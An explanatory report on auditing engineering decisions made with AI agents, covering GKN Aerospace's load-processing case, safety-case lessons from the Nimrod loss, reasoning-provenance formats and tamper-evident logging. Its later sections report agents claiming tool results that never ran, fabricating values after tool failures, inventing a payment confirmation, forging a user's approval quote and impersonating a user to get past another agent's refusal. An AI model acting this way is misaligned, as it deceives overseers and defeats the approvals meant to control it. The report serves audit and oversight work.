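# Auditing engineering decisions made with AI: what recorded simulator runs and checks can and cannot prove

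## What does an AI agent leave on record when it does engineering work?

Engineers rely largely on computer simulations to decide whether an engine part is strong enough or whether a power grid will withstand a fault. In safety-critical industries, they also keep a record of how they reached their decisions, because a customer, a certifier or an accident investigator may want to review it later. AI systems now do parts of this work, including preparing the inputs, starting the simulation, reading the results and drafting the report. Auditing a decision made with AI means examining the files left by the AI system and the software around it, and judging how much those files prove.

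*DUCTILE* (Pradas Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), a study of an AI agent at the jet-engine supplier GKN Aerospace, defines an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". At its centre is a large language model, which produces text one small piece at a time and picks each piece partly by chance, so the same request can lead to different steps each time. A tool is an ordinary program, such as a database or a simulator. The model cannot run a tool itself, so it writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a function and gives the values to feed it. A separate program, the harness, reads the call, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model uses to generate its next step. In most set-ups the harness also writes the log.

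In an example from Pradas Gómez and colleagues, an engineer asks for the yield strength of the titanium alloy Ti-6Al-4V at 400 °C, the stress at which the hot metal starts to deform permanently. A model without tools answers 880 megapascals, the value at room temperature. A model with access to a materials database writes a call containing the alloy and the temperature, and gets 620 megapascals. This second answer is correct, and anyone can trace it to a query and a database entry, but there is no such record for the first, which came from the model's training.

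A simulator is a program that calculates how a physical system would behave. In *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, Etingov and Biswas (2026) connected agents to PSS®E, a simulator that grid planners use, through a server that offered 21 approved functions. Given one plain-language request, an agent could load a test model of the Texas grid, short-circuit it at a named point after five seconds, clear the fault 0.3 seconds later, and save the voltage and frequency signals for ten generators. Siemens and Nvidia are developing commercial agents for electronics design that keep testing their decisions against physics-based software, according to Evertiq's *Siemens, Nvidia advance self-verifying agentic AI workflows* (2026).

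A check is a test with a stated pass condition, such as that no voltage falls below a limit. The trace logs the instructions, tool calls, inputs, outputs, errors and check results of one run in time order. The audit record consists of the trace and the files, software versions, approvals and reports that a firm keeps with it.

### One run, from request to report

The engines division of GKN Aerospace, in Sweden, makes jet-engine components. The component in the study is the turbine rear structure, which sits behind the low-pressure turbine and passes loads between neighbouring components. The engine manufacturer calculates the loads on the whole engine and sends them to GKN, which must show that its part can bear them. In the test case, a neighbouring component had changed, so GKN received 100 new load cases. The part's shape and its finite element model did not change. The model divides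 the part into many small pieces and solves for the stress in each. The task was to turn the new loads into input files for the model, following a written company procedure called the design practice.

The delivery differed from the previous one in four ways. The file was in YAML, but the company's tool reads JSON. Forces were in thousands of pounds instead of SI units. Two attachment points previously named port and starboard were now named left and right. Finally, an error in the manufacturer's export had understated every force in one direction, Fx. The manufacturer told GKN to multiply those forces by 1.04 instead of sending a corrected file.

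An ordinary script would stop at the unfamiliar format, and the simulation would fail on the unfamiliar names. Mistakes with the units or the factor are worse because the analysis runs to the end and gives a wrong answer. Pradas Gómez and colleagues class both as silent errors. An engineer glancing at the numbers would probably notice forces several thousand times too small, but would be less likely to notice a missing 4 percent.

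The DUCTILE approach divides the work between an AI agent and deterministic tools, which always give the same output for the same input. The agent reads the documents, adapts to odd inputs and writes the connecting code. The tools, which the company has verified beforehand, do the calculations. In practice the two roles overlap a little. A script the agent had written minutes earlier did the renaming and applied the factor, so unverified code determined the verified tool's input.

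The March 2026 preprint of *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) includes summaries of two engineers' sessions, so an outsider can follow a run step by step. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness. One engineer, who already knew such agents, gave it the whole task.

| Step | What happened | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The engineer pointed the agent to the task description and asked for a plan. | The wording of the request, the standing instructions to the model, the task file |
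| Reading | The agent opened the task description, the design practice, the new loads and the previous analysis. | An entry for each source, with the number and version of the design practice (1001, version 1) |
| Plan | The agent listed the mismatches and proposed seven steps. The engineer typed "yes". | The plan, the model's stated reasoning, the approval |
| Script | The agent read the manual of the loads tool and wrote an 85-line Python program. | The program, as a file |
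| Run | The harness ran the program, which called the loads tool. | The command, the printed output, any error messages |
| Checking | The agent listed the output folders, then opened a load file and the comparison with the old loads. | The calls and what came back |
| Report | The agent summed up the steps and warned that the new loads exceeded the old ones, in one case by about 30 percent. | The closing message, six input files, a table of extreme loads, a comparison report |
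| Review | The engineer read the program and the outputs for six minutes and accepted them. | Nothing in the conversation; the researchers noted it |

The whole arrangement depends on the human review in the bottom row, but that review took place outside the conversation between engineer and agent, so a firm that kept only the harness's log would have no sign of it. The printed output includes a message that the program had applied the 1.04 factor. This message seems to come from the agent's own program, so it is good evidence that the program reached that point but weaker evidence about the forces themselves. To check the forces, a reader has to compare the input numbers with the output numbers.

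The other engineer had never worked with an agent and asked for one small step at a time: convert the file, read it, change the units, rename the points. This engineer ran the scripts personally, eight times in 22 minutes, and looked at each result before going on. At one point the agent wrote code that relied on the loads tool having a renaming function, found no such function in the manual, and wrote a workaround. Only the trace records this correction; the final script shows no sign of it.

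Near the end, the engineer asked the agent to compare the work with the design practice. The agent found and fixed three departures, including a missing comparison with the old loads. The engineer asked for one final check, and the agent answered that the work now covered all the processing steps. The 1.04 factor was still missing, and the engineer was the one who remembered it. The agent's answer was not false, because the engineer had asked about the design practice and the factor was in the task description. The episode is easy to miss in the published account, where both engineers end up with identical files and the agent "adapted to this step-by-step supervision without difficulty".

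Two sessions give little evidence about reliability, so the researchers also had the agent repeat the task without an engineer. In the preprint, it processed the loads ten times. A language model judged whether each script dealt with all four deviations, and a program compared the final loads with a reference that a company expert had checked. All ten runs passed both tests. The journal version, published in July 2026, reports ten autonomous runs of a longer task, in which the agent also had to rerun the finite element model through a mock connection to the company's computing cluster. A company expert checked the full logs and results by hand and passed all ten runs. Ten passes in a row are still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as about one in four. In a variant, the researchers instructed the agent to stop if the inputs did not fit the design practice,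 and it stopped in all ten runs.

These results are from the final configuration. During development, the agent fetched the wrong document because a tool's description was wrong, encountered two company documents that contradicted each other on a solver setting, and made things up. The researchers found these problems by reading traces, and they addressed the model's errors by moving to larger models. The traces were therefore useful for diagnosis, which is a more modest use than proof.

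### What belongs in the record

Pradas Gómez and colleagues set twelve requirements for agents of this kind, and three of them directly concern the record. Inspectability means that engineers and auditors can look at the prompts, plans, tool calls and intermediate files, with no hidden state. Reproducibility means that the firm fixes and logs the inputs and the versions of the model, prompt and tools. Traceability means that every file has a link to the step that produced it, including the values passed to the tool, the printed output, the time and a checksum. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

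The test case did not fully meet the requirements on this list. The researchers left Claude Code's built-in instructions from its maker switched on alongside their own. The researchers' instructions told the agent to use the latest version of any tool unless the user named one, which conflicts with a rule about fixed versions, so the agent's plan named the loads package without a version number. None of this did any harm in a 22-minute session, but an auditor trying to rerun the script five years later might get a different version of the package.

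The reproducibility requirement also allows runs that are "cause-attributable" rather than reproducible, since a model that picks its words partly by chance may never take the same path twice. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) takes the same position on software development. On this view, instead of an identical rerun of the model, an auditor needs the version of the requirements, the state of the code before the change, the task settings, the change itself, the tool interactions and the check results, all linked to the version that the firm accepted.

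The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists what to keep for each tool call: which tool the model selected, the format the tool expects, the values it received, the result, and whatever later used that result. People tend to forget the last item, but without it an auditor who can see that a simulation ran cannot tell whether a number in the report came from it. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), which describes an agent system for power grids, ties every number in the agent's prose to a field in a stored tool output, and stores solver options, tool versions and timestamps with it. *StructureClaw* (2026), which covers structural engineering, similarly never counts a report as evidence that an analysis took place, and requires an analysis result or a check record in the trace for any number in the report.

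An agent's records are meant to make it auditable, which means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, both during the run and afterwards. An action such as running a solver produces an entry with inputs and outputs, but a decision, such as adapting to a strange input and carrying on, leaves at most some text in which the model set out its reasons.

### What people want the record to prove

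Verification shows that something meets its specification, or that the computer solved the equations correctly. In GridMind, the software accepts a solution only if the solver reports that it has converged and the power flowing into and out of each point of the network balances to within one ten-thousandth of the reference unit. A solution can pass this test even if the model of the network is years out of date.

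Validation shows that a model is right for its real use, which requires real-world measurements. For example, Etingov and Biswas's agent feeds the voltage and frequency recorded during a real disturbance into a model of a power plant, then compares the power output the model predicts with the measured output. If the curves differ, the model is wrong, even if the solver converged cleanly.

Almost all of the GKN agent's checks were verification against a written procedure. Neither the agent nor the engineers could check whether 1.04 was the correct factor; the engineers relied on the manufacturer for it.

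When somebody opens the record of such a run and asks whether it proves that all was well, the question may therefore mean any of four things:

1. That the runs took place. The harness really did run this version of the loads tool on this file, and these six input files are what came out.
2. That the result is correct. The forces in the files are the ones the part will bear, in the right units and with the factor applied.
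3. Why the agent chose as it did. It renamed the attachment points and went on working, and it gave reasons, which may or may not be what actually led it there.
4. That the choice was justified. Faced with a delivery that did not fit the procedure, it was right to adapt and carry on. The same agent, given the same four deviations and a different instruction, stopped and called for an engineer, and nothing in the computation settles which of the two GKN should have wanted.

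## How does a trace of computation differ from a justification?

The trace is enough to explain why GKN's agent adapted to the odd delivery under one instruction and stopped under another. To decide which instruction was better, GKN would have to consider factors outside the run, such as how often deliveries contain errors and what an unnoticed error would cost.

### Explaining a decision and defending it

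Most philosophers who write about reasons now begin by separating motivating reasons from normative ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. A motivating reason is a consideration that a person took to favour an action and acted on. A normative reason really does favour the action, roughly as a well-informed, impartial observer would judge. An earlier encyclopedia entry with the same title gives an example. Galahad does something pointless in the mistaken belief that it will serve indefensible aims. Galahad's beliefs and desires explain the behaviour but do not justify it.

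Hans Reichenbach drew a related distinction for science in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He separated the context of discovery, which is how a scientist arrived at an idea, from the context of justification, which is how the scientist can defend it to others. For example, a theory that came to someone in a dream may still have excellent evidence behind it.

Whatever justifies multiplying by 1.04 is the same in the two engineers' sessions at GKN, even though the agent applied the correction itself in one session and the engineer had to remember it in the other.

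A trace mostly records how an agent reached its answer, but some of its entries are also evidence for that answer. A solver result, for example, is a reason to believe the answer if the underlying model is good. The log does not usually establish that the model is good, and a reader who has just followed forty orderly steps to a result can easily forget to check.

### The 1.04 factor as an argument

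The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described what must accompany a piece of evidence for it to support a conclusion. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), a proposal for recording the reasoning of AI agents, goes through Toulmin's 1958 example: Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably Harry is a British subject. The claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the data is his birth in Bermuda. The warrant is the general rule that connects them, that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. The statutes on nationality are the backing for that rule. "Presumably" is the qualifier, which sets the strength of the claim. A rebuttal is a condition under which the claim would fail, such as both of Harry's parents having been aliens.

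Logs, like ordinary arguments, contain the claim and the data but leave out most of the rest of the argument. The table below sets out the case for the 1.04 factor in Toulmin's form. The claim is that the Fx forces in GKN's six input files are the right ones for the strength analysis.

| Part of the argument | For the 1.04 factor | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The manufacturer's export understated the Fx forces, the stated correction is 1.04, and the program multiplied by it. | The task description as the agent read it, the program, the forces before and after |
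| Warrant | A firm that receives loads may correct them as the sender directs. | Nothing; the agent went ahead as if it held |
| Backing | The manufacturer calculates the loads for the whole engine, and some agreement settles who there may issue a correction. | No name and no agreement |
| Qualifier | Presumably, and for this delivery. | No limit on the factor's use |
| Rebuttal | Unless the error differs between load cases, someone has already corrected the file, or the figure is a typing mistake. | A comparison with the old loads, which might expose a gross error |

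The trace is strong evidence about the data, because the numbers can be compared. A thousand pounds of force is about 4,448 newtons, so the forces in the files should be 4,448 times the numbers in the delivery, except for the Fx forces, which should be 4,626 times. If these ratios hold across all 100 load cases, nobody can reasonably doubt that the multiplication took place.

It is harder to establish who authorised the figure, because the trace ends at the task description where the agent found it. Somebody at GKN presumably wrote that description after hearing from the manufacturer. The manufacturer is a good authority on its own loads, but a firm of that size employs many people who could send a message about a faulty export, and only some of them are responsible for the loads.

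The scope of the factor is just as unclear. The exact correction would be 1.0417 if the exported forces were 4 percent below the true ones, and 1.04 if the true forces were 4 percent above the exported ones. The difference is under 0.2 percent and probably harmless, but a reader cannot tell from the trace which of the two the manufacturer meant. A larger error could occur if the manufacturer repaired its export software and someone at GKN copied the old task description for the next delivery. The agent would read the document, apply the factor and leave a trace as tidy as before, with every Fx force 4 percent too high.

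More detailed logging of the run would not help with either problem. Filing the manufacturer's correction notice with the trace probably would, if the notice included the name of the person who issued it, the cause of the error and the load cases it covered. Somebody would still have to judge whether the notice is good enough.

### How safety cases connect evidence to claims

Engineers in hazardous industries set out justifications in a document called a safety case. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which guides operators of British military aircraft, defines this as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The wider term "assurance case" also covers arguments about security or reliability. The manual cites Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who observed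 that people tend to gather evidence and neglect the argument. Kelly held that an argument without evidence is "unfounded" and that evidence without an argument is "unexplained", however much of it there is. The manual compares this to a trial, where a lawyer has to show the jury why the exhibits support the client's story. By this comparison, a trace is a well-ordered set of exhibits, and someone still has to explain why it supports the engineering decision.

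Kelly also held that nobody can argue that a system is safe without saying where and how people will use it. The 1.04 factor is a small example of this problem because its scope is missing.

Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, was developed at York in the 1990s and shows the argument as a tree. Rectangles hold the claims, called goals. Parallelograms explain how the author splits a goal into smaller ones, and circles at the bottom point to the evidence. Other shapes hold context and assumptions. For GKN, the top goal might be that the input files contain the loads the part will bear. The author could split it into one goal for each oddity in the delivery, so the format, the units, the names of the attachment points and the Fx error would each get a branch. Most of the circles would point to logs and comparisons. On the Fx branch, however, the author would also have to draw an oval with the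 assumption that 1.04 is the correct figure. The author does not have to prove an assumption in GSN, but a reviewer can see it and ask about it.

Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2020, is stricter. The author must state why each piece of evidence supports the claim above it, which amounts to writing out Toulmin's warrant. The author must also look for reasons to doubt each step, called defeaters, and record them in the case with their answers. A later reviewer can then see the doubts and answers as well as the conclusion.

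Chang and Chang point out that an objection can target an argument's premises, the rule that connects them to the conclusion, or the conclusion itself. All three kinds of objection are possible for the load factor. The program may have skipped some of the load cases, which a reader can check in the files. The correction may have come from someone without authority over the loads, in which case the forces might still be right, but GKN would have lost its reason for thinking so. Or a repaired export may arrive next month with different forces. A better trace could remove only the doubt about skipped load cases.

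### A safety case with plenty of paper

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage where the crew could not fight a fire. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod had a safety case, which the Ministry of Defence had outsourced to the aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, for several hundred thousand pounds. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. About 40 percent of the hazards were still open, including the one that destroyed the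 aircraft.

The statements in the case looked like findings, and several of them were false. The Military Aviation Authority goes through them:

- The case credited the zone where the fire broke out with a fire detection and suppression system. It had neither.
- According to the case, the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started. Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, to feed an extra air-conditioning system.
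- The case relied on insulation to keep the pipe's surface cool. Some stretches of pipe had no insulation, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition.
- The case put leaks from fuel couplings at one in a million flying hours. Service records showed about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 one a fortnight.

Any mechanic who worked on the aircraft could have corrected most of this list. An auditor who checked only that each hazard had an entry, and each entry a reference, would have found little wrong with those statements. Haddon-Cave's twelve general complaints about military safety cases include audits that examine the process but not the substance. A former railway inspector had similarly told an earlier inquiry into a train crash that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

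Haddon-Cave blamed the attitude of the people involved more than the format. The inquiry found a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. People who start from that belief write a case to confirm it. Haddon-Cave therefore wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their authors would try to manage risk instead of assuming safety. In the 2017 speech, he also warned that he had seen GSN diagrams yards long and thought their complexity gave false comfort.

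Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, passes this lesson on to its inspectors in *Safety cases*, which has an appendix on the Nimrod's failings. But *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) still lists confirmation bias, cases written after the fact and cases treated as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice. Hawkins expects more from a better process, in which people look for ways the system may be unsafe, than from new notations and tools. The Military Aviation Authority refuses to publish a safety case template because it fears people would fill it in without thinking.

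That raises doubts about the 2026 proposals for recording an AI agent's justifications. They consist largely of new forms, which a language model usually fills in.

### Recording the agent's reasons as it works

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, add the agent's reasons to the ordinary log. At every step the agent must record an intent (why it is taking the step), an observation (how it interprets the result) and an inference (what it will do in response). Each has its own field, so a firm can search and compare thousands of runs. Other fields hold successive versions of the plan, the hypotheses the agent rejected, and the chain of people and systems that gave it permission to act.

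They argue for asking an agent its reasons at the time, because nobody can reliably work them out later. In their example, an agent investigates why clients cannot reach a database and checks the listeners, the programs that accept connections. Two runs could make identical tool calls for different reasons. One might check the listeners because its plan covers each layer of the system in turn, and the other because the agent noticed a telltale code in the error message.

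The agent then finds that one of the three machines had run out of memory. Its final verdict lists the alternatives it ruled out and cites the step that ruled out each one, which is close to what Toulmin meant by dealing with a rebuttal. One of those entries has every field filled in and cites a real step, but the step does not support the conclusion. The entry rules out a network fault by citing step 1, with the reason "All nodes reachable". Step 1 was a name lookup that returned three addresses, and such a lookup gets addresses from a directory without contacting the machines themselves. The next step, which queried all three machines, would have been much better evidence.

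Vispute and Kadam accept that an agent reporting on itself may rationalise. As a partial remedy, they run separate programs that capture the agent's tool calls and compare them with its account. This would expose an agent that reports a search in Montreal when its call named Ashburn, but not the weak inference about the network, because the agent did run the lookup and copied the output correctly. They have partly deployed the method and planned how to evaluate it, but have no full results yet.

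The permissions field also records less than it might seem to. In the database example, it lists the on-call team, the access policy and the agent's right to read monitoring data. At GKN, a similar field would show which engineer set the agent to work, but not who at the manufacturer vouched for the 1.04.

### Comparing what an agent treats as settled with its evidence

In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) examine a finished trace instead of asking the agent for its reasons. They split the user's request into separate requirements and ask three yes-or-no questions about each requirement at each step, which gives eight possible combinations of answers. The questions are whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled, whether the trace contains internal evidence for it (in the agent's own reflections or the inputs it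 wrote for tools), and whether the trace contains external evidence for it (in what the tools returned).

| Treated as settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
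| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

The agent's behaviour fits the evidence in the top four rows but not in the bottom four. A language model proposes the answers and must cite the trace entry that supports each one. Ordinary code then discards answers with unsuitable citations and assigns the label.

The team applied this method to 548 traces of agents that answered research questions with tools such as web search and a calculator. An annotator wrote reference reports by hand for 32 of the traces. The method's reports recovered 82 percent of the requirements on average when scored strictly against those references. The same language model recovered 6 percent when asked to fill in the whole report in one go, and about three-quarters of its reports scored zero. This suggests that most of the improvement comes from the pointers and the fixed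 rules. The method did worse, at 64 percent, on a set of older traces that contained mainly the agent's internal reasoning and no explicit tool calls.

Vineis and colleagues also turned the reports into plain-language explanations. Human raters compared these with explanations that the model wrote directly from the trace, using four criteria for each of 26 traces. They preferred the explanations made from the reports in 80 of the 104 comparisons and the direct ones in one. All the tasks were question-answering, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on an engineering run.

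The GKN sessions suggest where such a label would help. The agent told the step-by-step engineer that the work covered every processing step when the load factor was still missing. If the factor had been on the list of requirements, the label would have been "ungrounded", which would have warned a reviewer. But in the tests, the program drew up its list from the user's request at the start, and a list based on the engineer's question about the design practice might have left the factor out.

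The other session shows how easy the labels can be to earn. The printed message about the factor would count as external evidence because it came back as tool output, even though the agent had written the program that printed it. "Self grounded" is even easier to earn, since an agent can get it from its own remarks alone. Vineis and colleagues state that they do not assess whether the agent's answer is correct, and that they can explain only logged behaviour. An agent that applied the wrong factor from an outdated task description would still count as well grounded.

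### A form with a space for the warrant

Chang and Chang's TRACE (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence) comes closest to Toulmin. It is a fixed format for recording an argument, with fields for the claim, the kind of reasoning it needs, the evidence, the warrants, the objections and a verdict. Under TRACE, a system may not store a memory, approve a plan or make any other lasting change without a record that includes a verdict.

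The TRACE format also shows whether each part of an argument was stated in the source, elicited by a question, reconstructed by the evaluator, absent, or contradicted by something else in the source. For the load factor, a TRACE record could mark the warrant as reconstructed and the backing as absent, so an engineer would know what to ask the manufacturer for. The record also includes a score for how much of the argument the evaluator had to supply, so that readers don't mistake a charitable reading for the original argument.

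Chang and Chang examine an argument many people would accept, that schools should fund music to raise mathematics scores because pupils who take music lessons do better in mathematics. They split it into three claims. The first, that lessons and scores are linked, is acceptable if the data support it. The second, that lessons cause the higher scores, remains undecided because richer families may account for both, and the record lists the experiments that would settle it. The third, that schools should fund music to raise scores, fails as it stands because it depends on the second. An ordinary log of a model producing the original argument would not contain these assessments, the reasons for them or the proposed experiments.

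The software that accepts these records checks that they fit the format, but a warrant can fit the format and still be false. Once an argument has been entered in the form, some verdicts, such as whether a deduction is valid, follow mechanically. But a model or a person has to enter the argument, choosing the warrant and deciding which objections count. Chang and Chang say that this step needs to be measured separately against human judgment. They also say that the scores measure compliance with a stated policy and are not an objective measure of the quality of reasoning.

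Chang and Chang's approach is circular in that they argue at length that language models do not really reason, yet their standard procedure for writing a record uses language models. The reply is that a model's suggestions become checkable once they are in separate fields. That is partly fair, but somebody still has to check them, and listing the Nimrod's hazards in separate entries did not ensure that they were properly checked. Chang and Chang have not yet tested whether systems that use these records make better decisions, and their longest example, a flood rescue, is an illustration rather than a test.

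A TRACE verdict is advice on whether the evidence supports the claim, and it gives nobody permission to act. Whoever uses the record applies their own policy and may hold back a claim marked as accepted in the record if the stakes are high enough. Even with every field complete, GKN would still need a rule on whose word it accepts for a change to the loads, and an engineer to apply that rule.

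## Can the record be trusted to show what was run?

The discussion of the 1.04 factor assumed that the trace is accurate. An auditor who compares the forces before and after the multiplication trusts that the harness ran the logged program on the logged files and that nobody edited the entries afterwards. Whether the record can prove even this much depends on who wrote each entry and where the firm kept it.

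### Who writes the log

The harness's log contains both its own entries and text the model wrote, such as the closing report. The simulator usually keeps a separate log, and so does the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines on a shared computing cluster.

A language model can write "the analysis converged" whether or not an analysis ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 older models with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. The worst model reported a tool result without having run a tool in 42.5 percent of its runs, while two models never did this. The harness's log is better evidence than the model's statement, because ordinary code writes an entry when a tool returns something. But an auditor has to know how the harness works to read its log correctly.

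In 469 runs of commercial models, no tool ran. In 462 of those, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in a single response, and the harness ended the run at the final answer without executing the call. The transcript of such a run can contain a well-formed call followed by a plausible temperature, and the only sign that nothing ran is the missing result between them. An auditor who only counted calls would therefore include calls that were never executed.

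A harness can also execute something other than what the model wrote. Gurram did this deliberately, for example by changing London to Manchester after the model had written its call. In 157 cases, a previously correct answer became wrong because the agent never repeated the call with the right value. The model's own call had been correct in 152 of them, which Gurram could tell because the logs kept both the call the model wrote and the call that was executed. An engineering harness that converts units or fills in default settings also changes calls, so its log needs both versions to show whether the model's own call was correct.

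### Reports of work that never happened

In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often described running Python code when it had no tool for running code. Newer models still make such false reports, but less often.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, in 0.18 percent of training episodes the model's final report contradicted what it had done. The rate on the same tasks was 0.59 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the GKN preprint. The automatic classifier flagged only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. Even at 0.18 percent, a firm with 10,000 runs a year would get about 18 false reports, if its work resembles the training tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times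 as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports of completed actions and checks.

A model may give a false report when a tool fails. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built 1,024 tasks in which the agent had to call a tool that always returned something unusable. In 14.1 percent of responses, the model either gave a value that the tool's output could not support or declined to answer by citing a made-up rule. The rate was 24.7 percent under the standard instructions of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. None of the nine frameworks they examined included instructions to the model for handling a tool failure. Adding one sentence that required the model to write OK or FAILED before answering cut the rate from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. With a simulator, the harness can log the program's exit code and the solver's convergence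 message directly instead of relying on the model to report a failure.

An agent can act on results it has invented. In one run from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent clicked a Pay button and reported a dialog confirming the payment, although no tool output contained one. It then created real calendar events from booking details it had never received. An auditor who traced those events back through the record would find no tool output containing the booking details.

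Recorded approvals can also be fabricated. While monitoring its own staff's use of the model, Anthropic found a case where a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model passed the check by supplying a quotation the user had never written. In another case, a second agent had refused to post a code review without a direct order from a person. The user had typed only "post". The model tried to start a fresh agent with a message in the user's name, which said that the user had written the review and wanted no further questions. A safety check blocked the command. Otherwise, the new agent's trace would have opened with what looked like a human instruction.

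Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. They still matter for a record like GKN's, where the engineer approves the plan by typing "yes". That entry is good evidence only if the agent cannot write to the place where the harness records the engineer's messages.

### Making later changes visible

Someone may also alter an accurate entry afterwards. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists tamper-evident logs among the requirements for accountability in fields such as power grids and robotics. These logs make changes to an entry detectable, but do not prevent them.

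Records that reveal tampering depend on hashes, which are checksums designed to resist deliberate forgery. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody has found a practical way to make a different file that gives that string.

A hash chain links the entries of a log. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, each row stores a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash, which is computed from the other two and the row's content. If somebody changes row 5 of a log from "multiplied by 1.04" to "multiplied by 1.05", the row no longer matches its hash. If the forger recomputes that hash, it no longer matches the copy in row 6. Correcting that copy makes row 6's own hash wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

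A forger with full access to the log can quickly recompute every row. aiAuthZ addresses this by copying the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. A rewritten chain would then end in a hash that doesn't match the stored copy.

A trusted timestamp proves that a file existed by a given time, though the file may be much older. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) builds on RFC 3161, the internet standard for trusted timestamps. The firm sends a hash of the file to a timestamping service, which returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. The service never receives the file itself, so any confidential loads in it stay within the firm. If the firm timestamps its log only once a month, someone could rewrite up to a month of recent entries unnoticed.

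With a hash chain, checking one entry against the final hash means going through every later entry. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, makes this much quicker. For eight records with hashes h1 to h8, the software joins h1 and h2 and hashes the result to get h12, then does the same with the other pairs. It repeats this with the new hashes until only one, the root, remains. The firm then deposits the root with an outsider.

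```
                     root
               /              \
         h1234                  h5678 *
        /     \                /      \
    h12 *      h34          h56        h78
    /  \      /   \         /  \       /  \
  h1    h2  h3    h4 *    h5    h6   h7    h8
```

Suppose record 3 is the entry for GKN's run of the loads tool, and the engine manufacturer wants proof that it belongs to the log. GKN hands over record 3 and the three hashes with a star. The manufacturer then does four things:

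1. It hashes record 3 to get h3.
2. It combines h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. It combines h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. It combines h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the root lodged earlier.

If the two roots match, record 3 was in the log when GKN lodged the root, and nobody has changed it since. The manufacturer never sees the other seven records, which may concern other customers. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million records needs 20 hashes. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents, cites a design in which the proof for a log of 80 million events takes 3 kilobytes.

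A public transparency log is a Merkle tree that anyone can inspect. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It offers proofs that an entry is in the log, and consistency proofs that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged, so the operator cannot remove an old entry without detection. An engineering firm could post the root hashes of its records to such a log while keeping the records private.

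### Unlogged and falsely logged events

These safeguards protect an entry only after it enters the log. If the harness logs a run that never took place, the false entry still gets a valid hash, and if it fails to log a real run, there is no entry to protect. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a recorder for agents on long tasks, guarantees that nobody can secretly change recorded events, but it explicitly does not aim to ensure that every event reaches the recorder.

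*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a simple proof that signing a log cannot show that the log is complete. Two firms could have identical signed logs even though one of them also carried out a forbidden action and left it out. Every signature and hash would be valid in both logs, so an auditor could not tell from them which firm broke the rules. It is easier to show a violation than to show compliance, since one authentic entry for a forbidden action may be enough to disprove a claim of compliance.

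The same paper cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a harness's log of its own activity. A hash chain over that log exposed none of them, while a second log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. The sample is small, but the hash chain's failure is expected given how hash chains work. It is also a good argument for spending money on a second recorder before cryptography.

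Engineering firms may already have systems that can be used to check a harness's log. A cluster scheduler lists every job it started, and the licence server for a commercial simulator typically records when somebody opened the program. If the harness's log shows six solver runs and the scheduler lists nine, someone has to explain the other three. The machine that hosts the simulator could also issue a signed receipt for each job, with the hashes of the input and output files.

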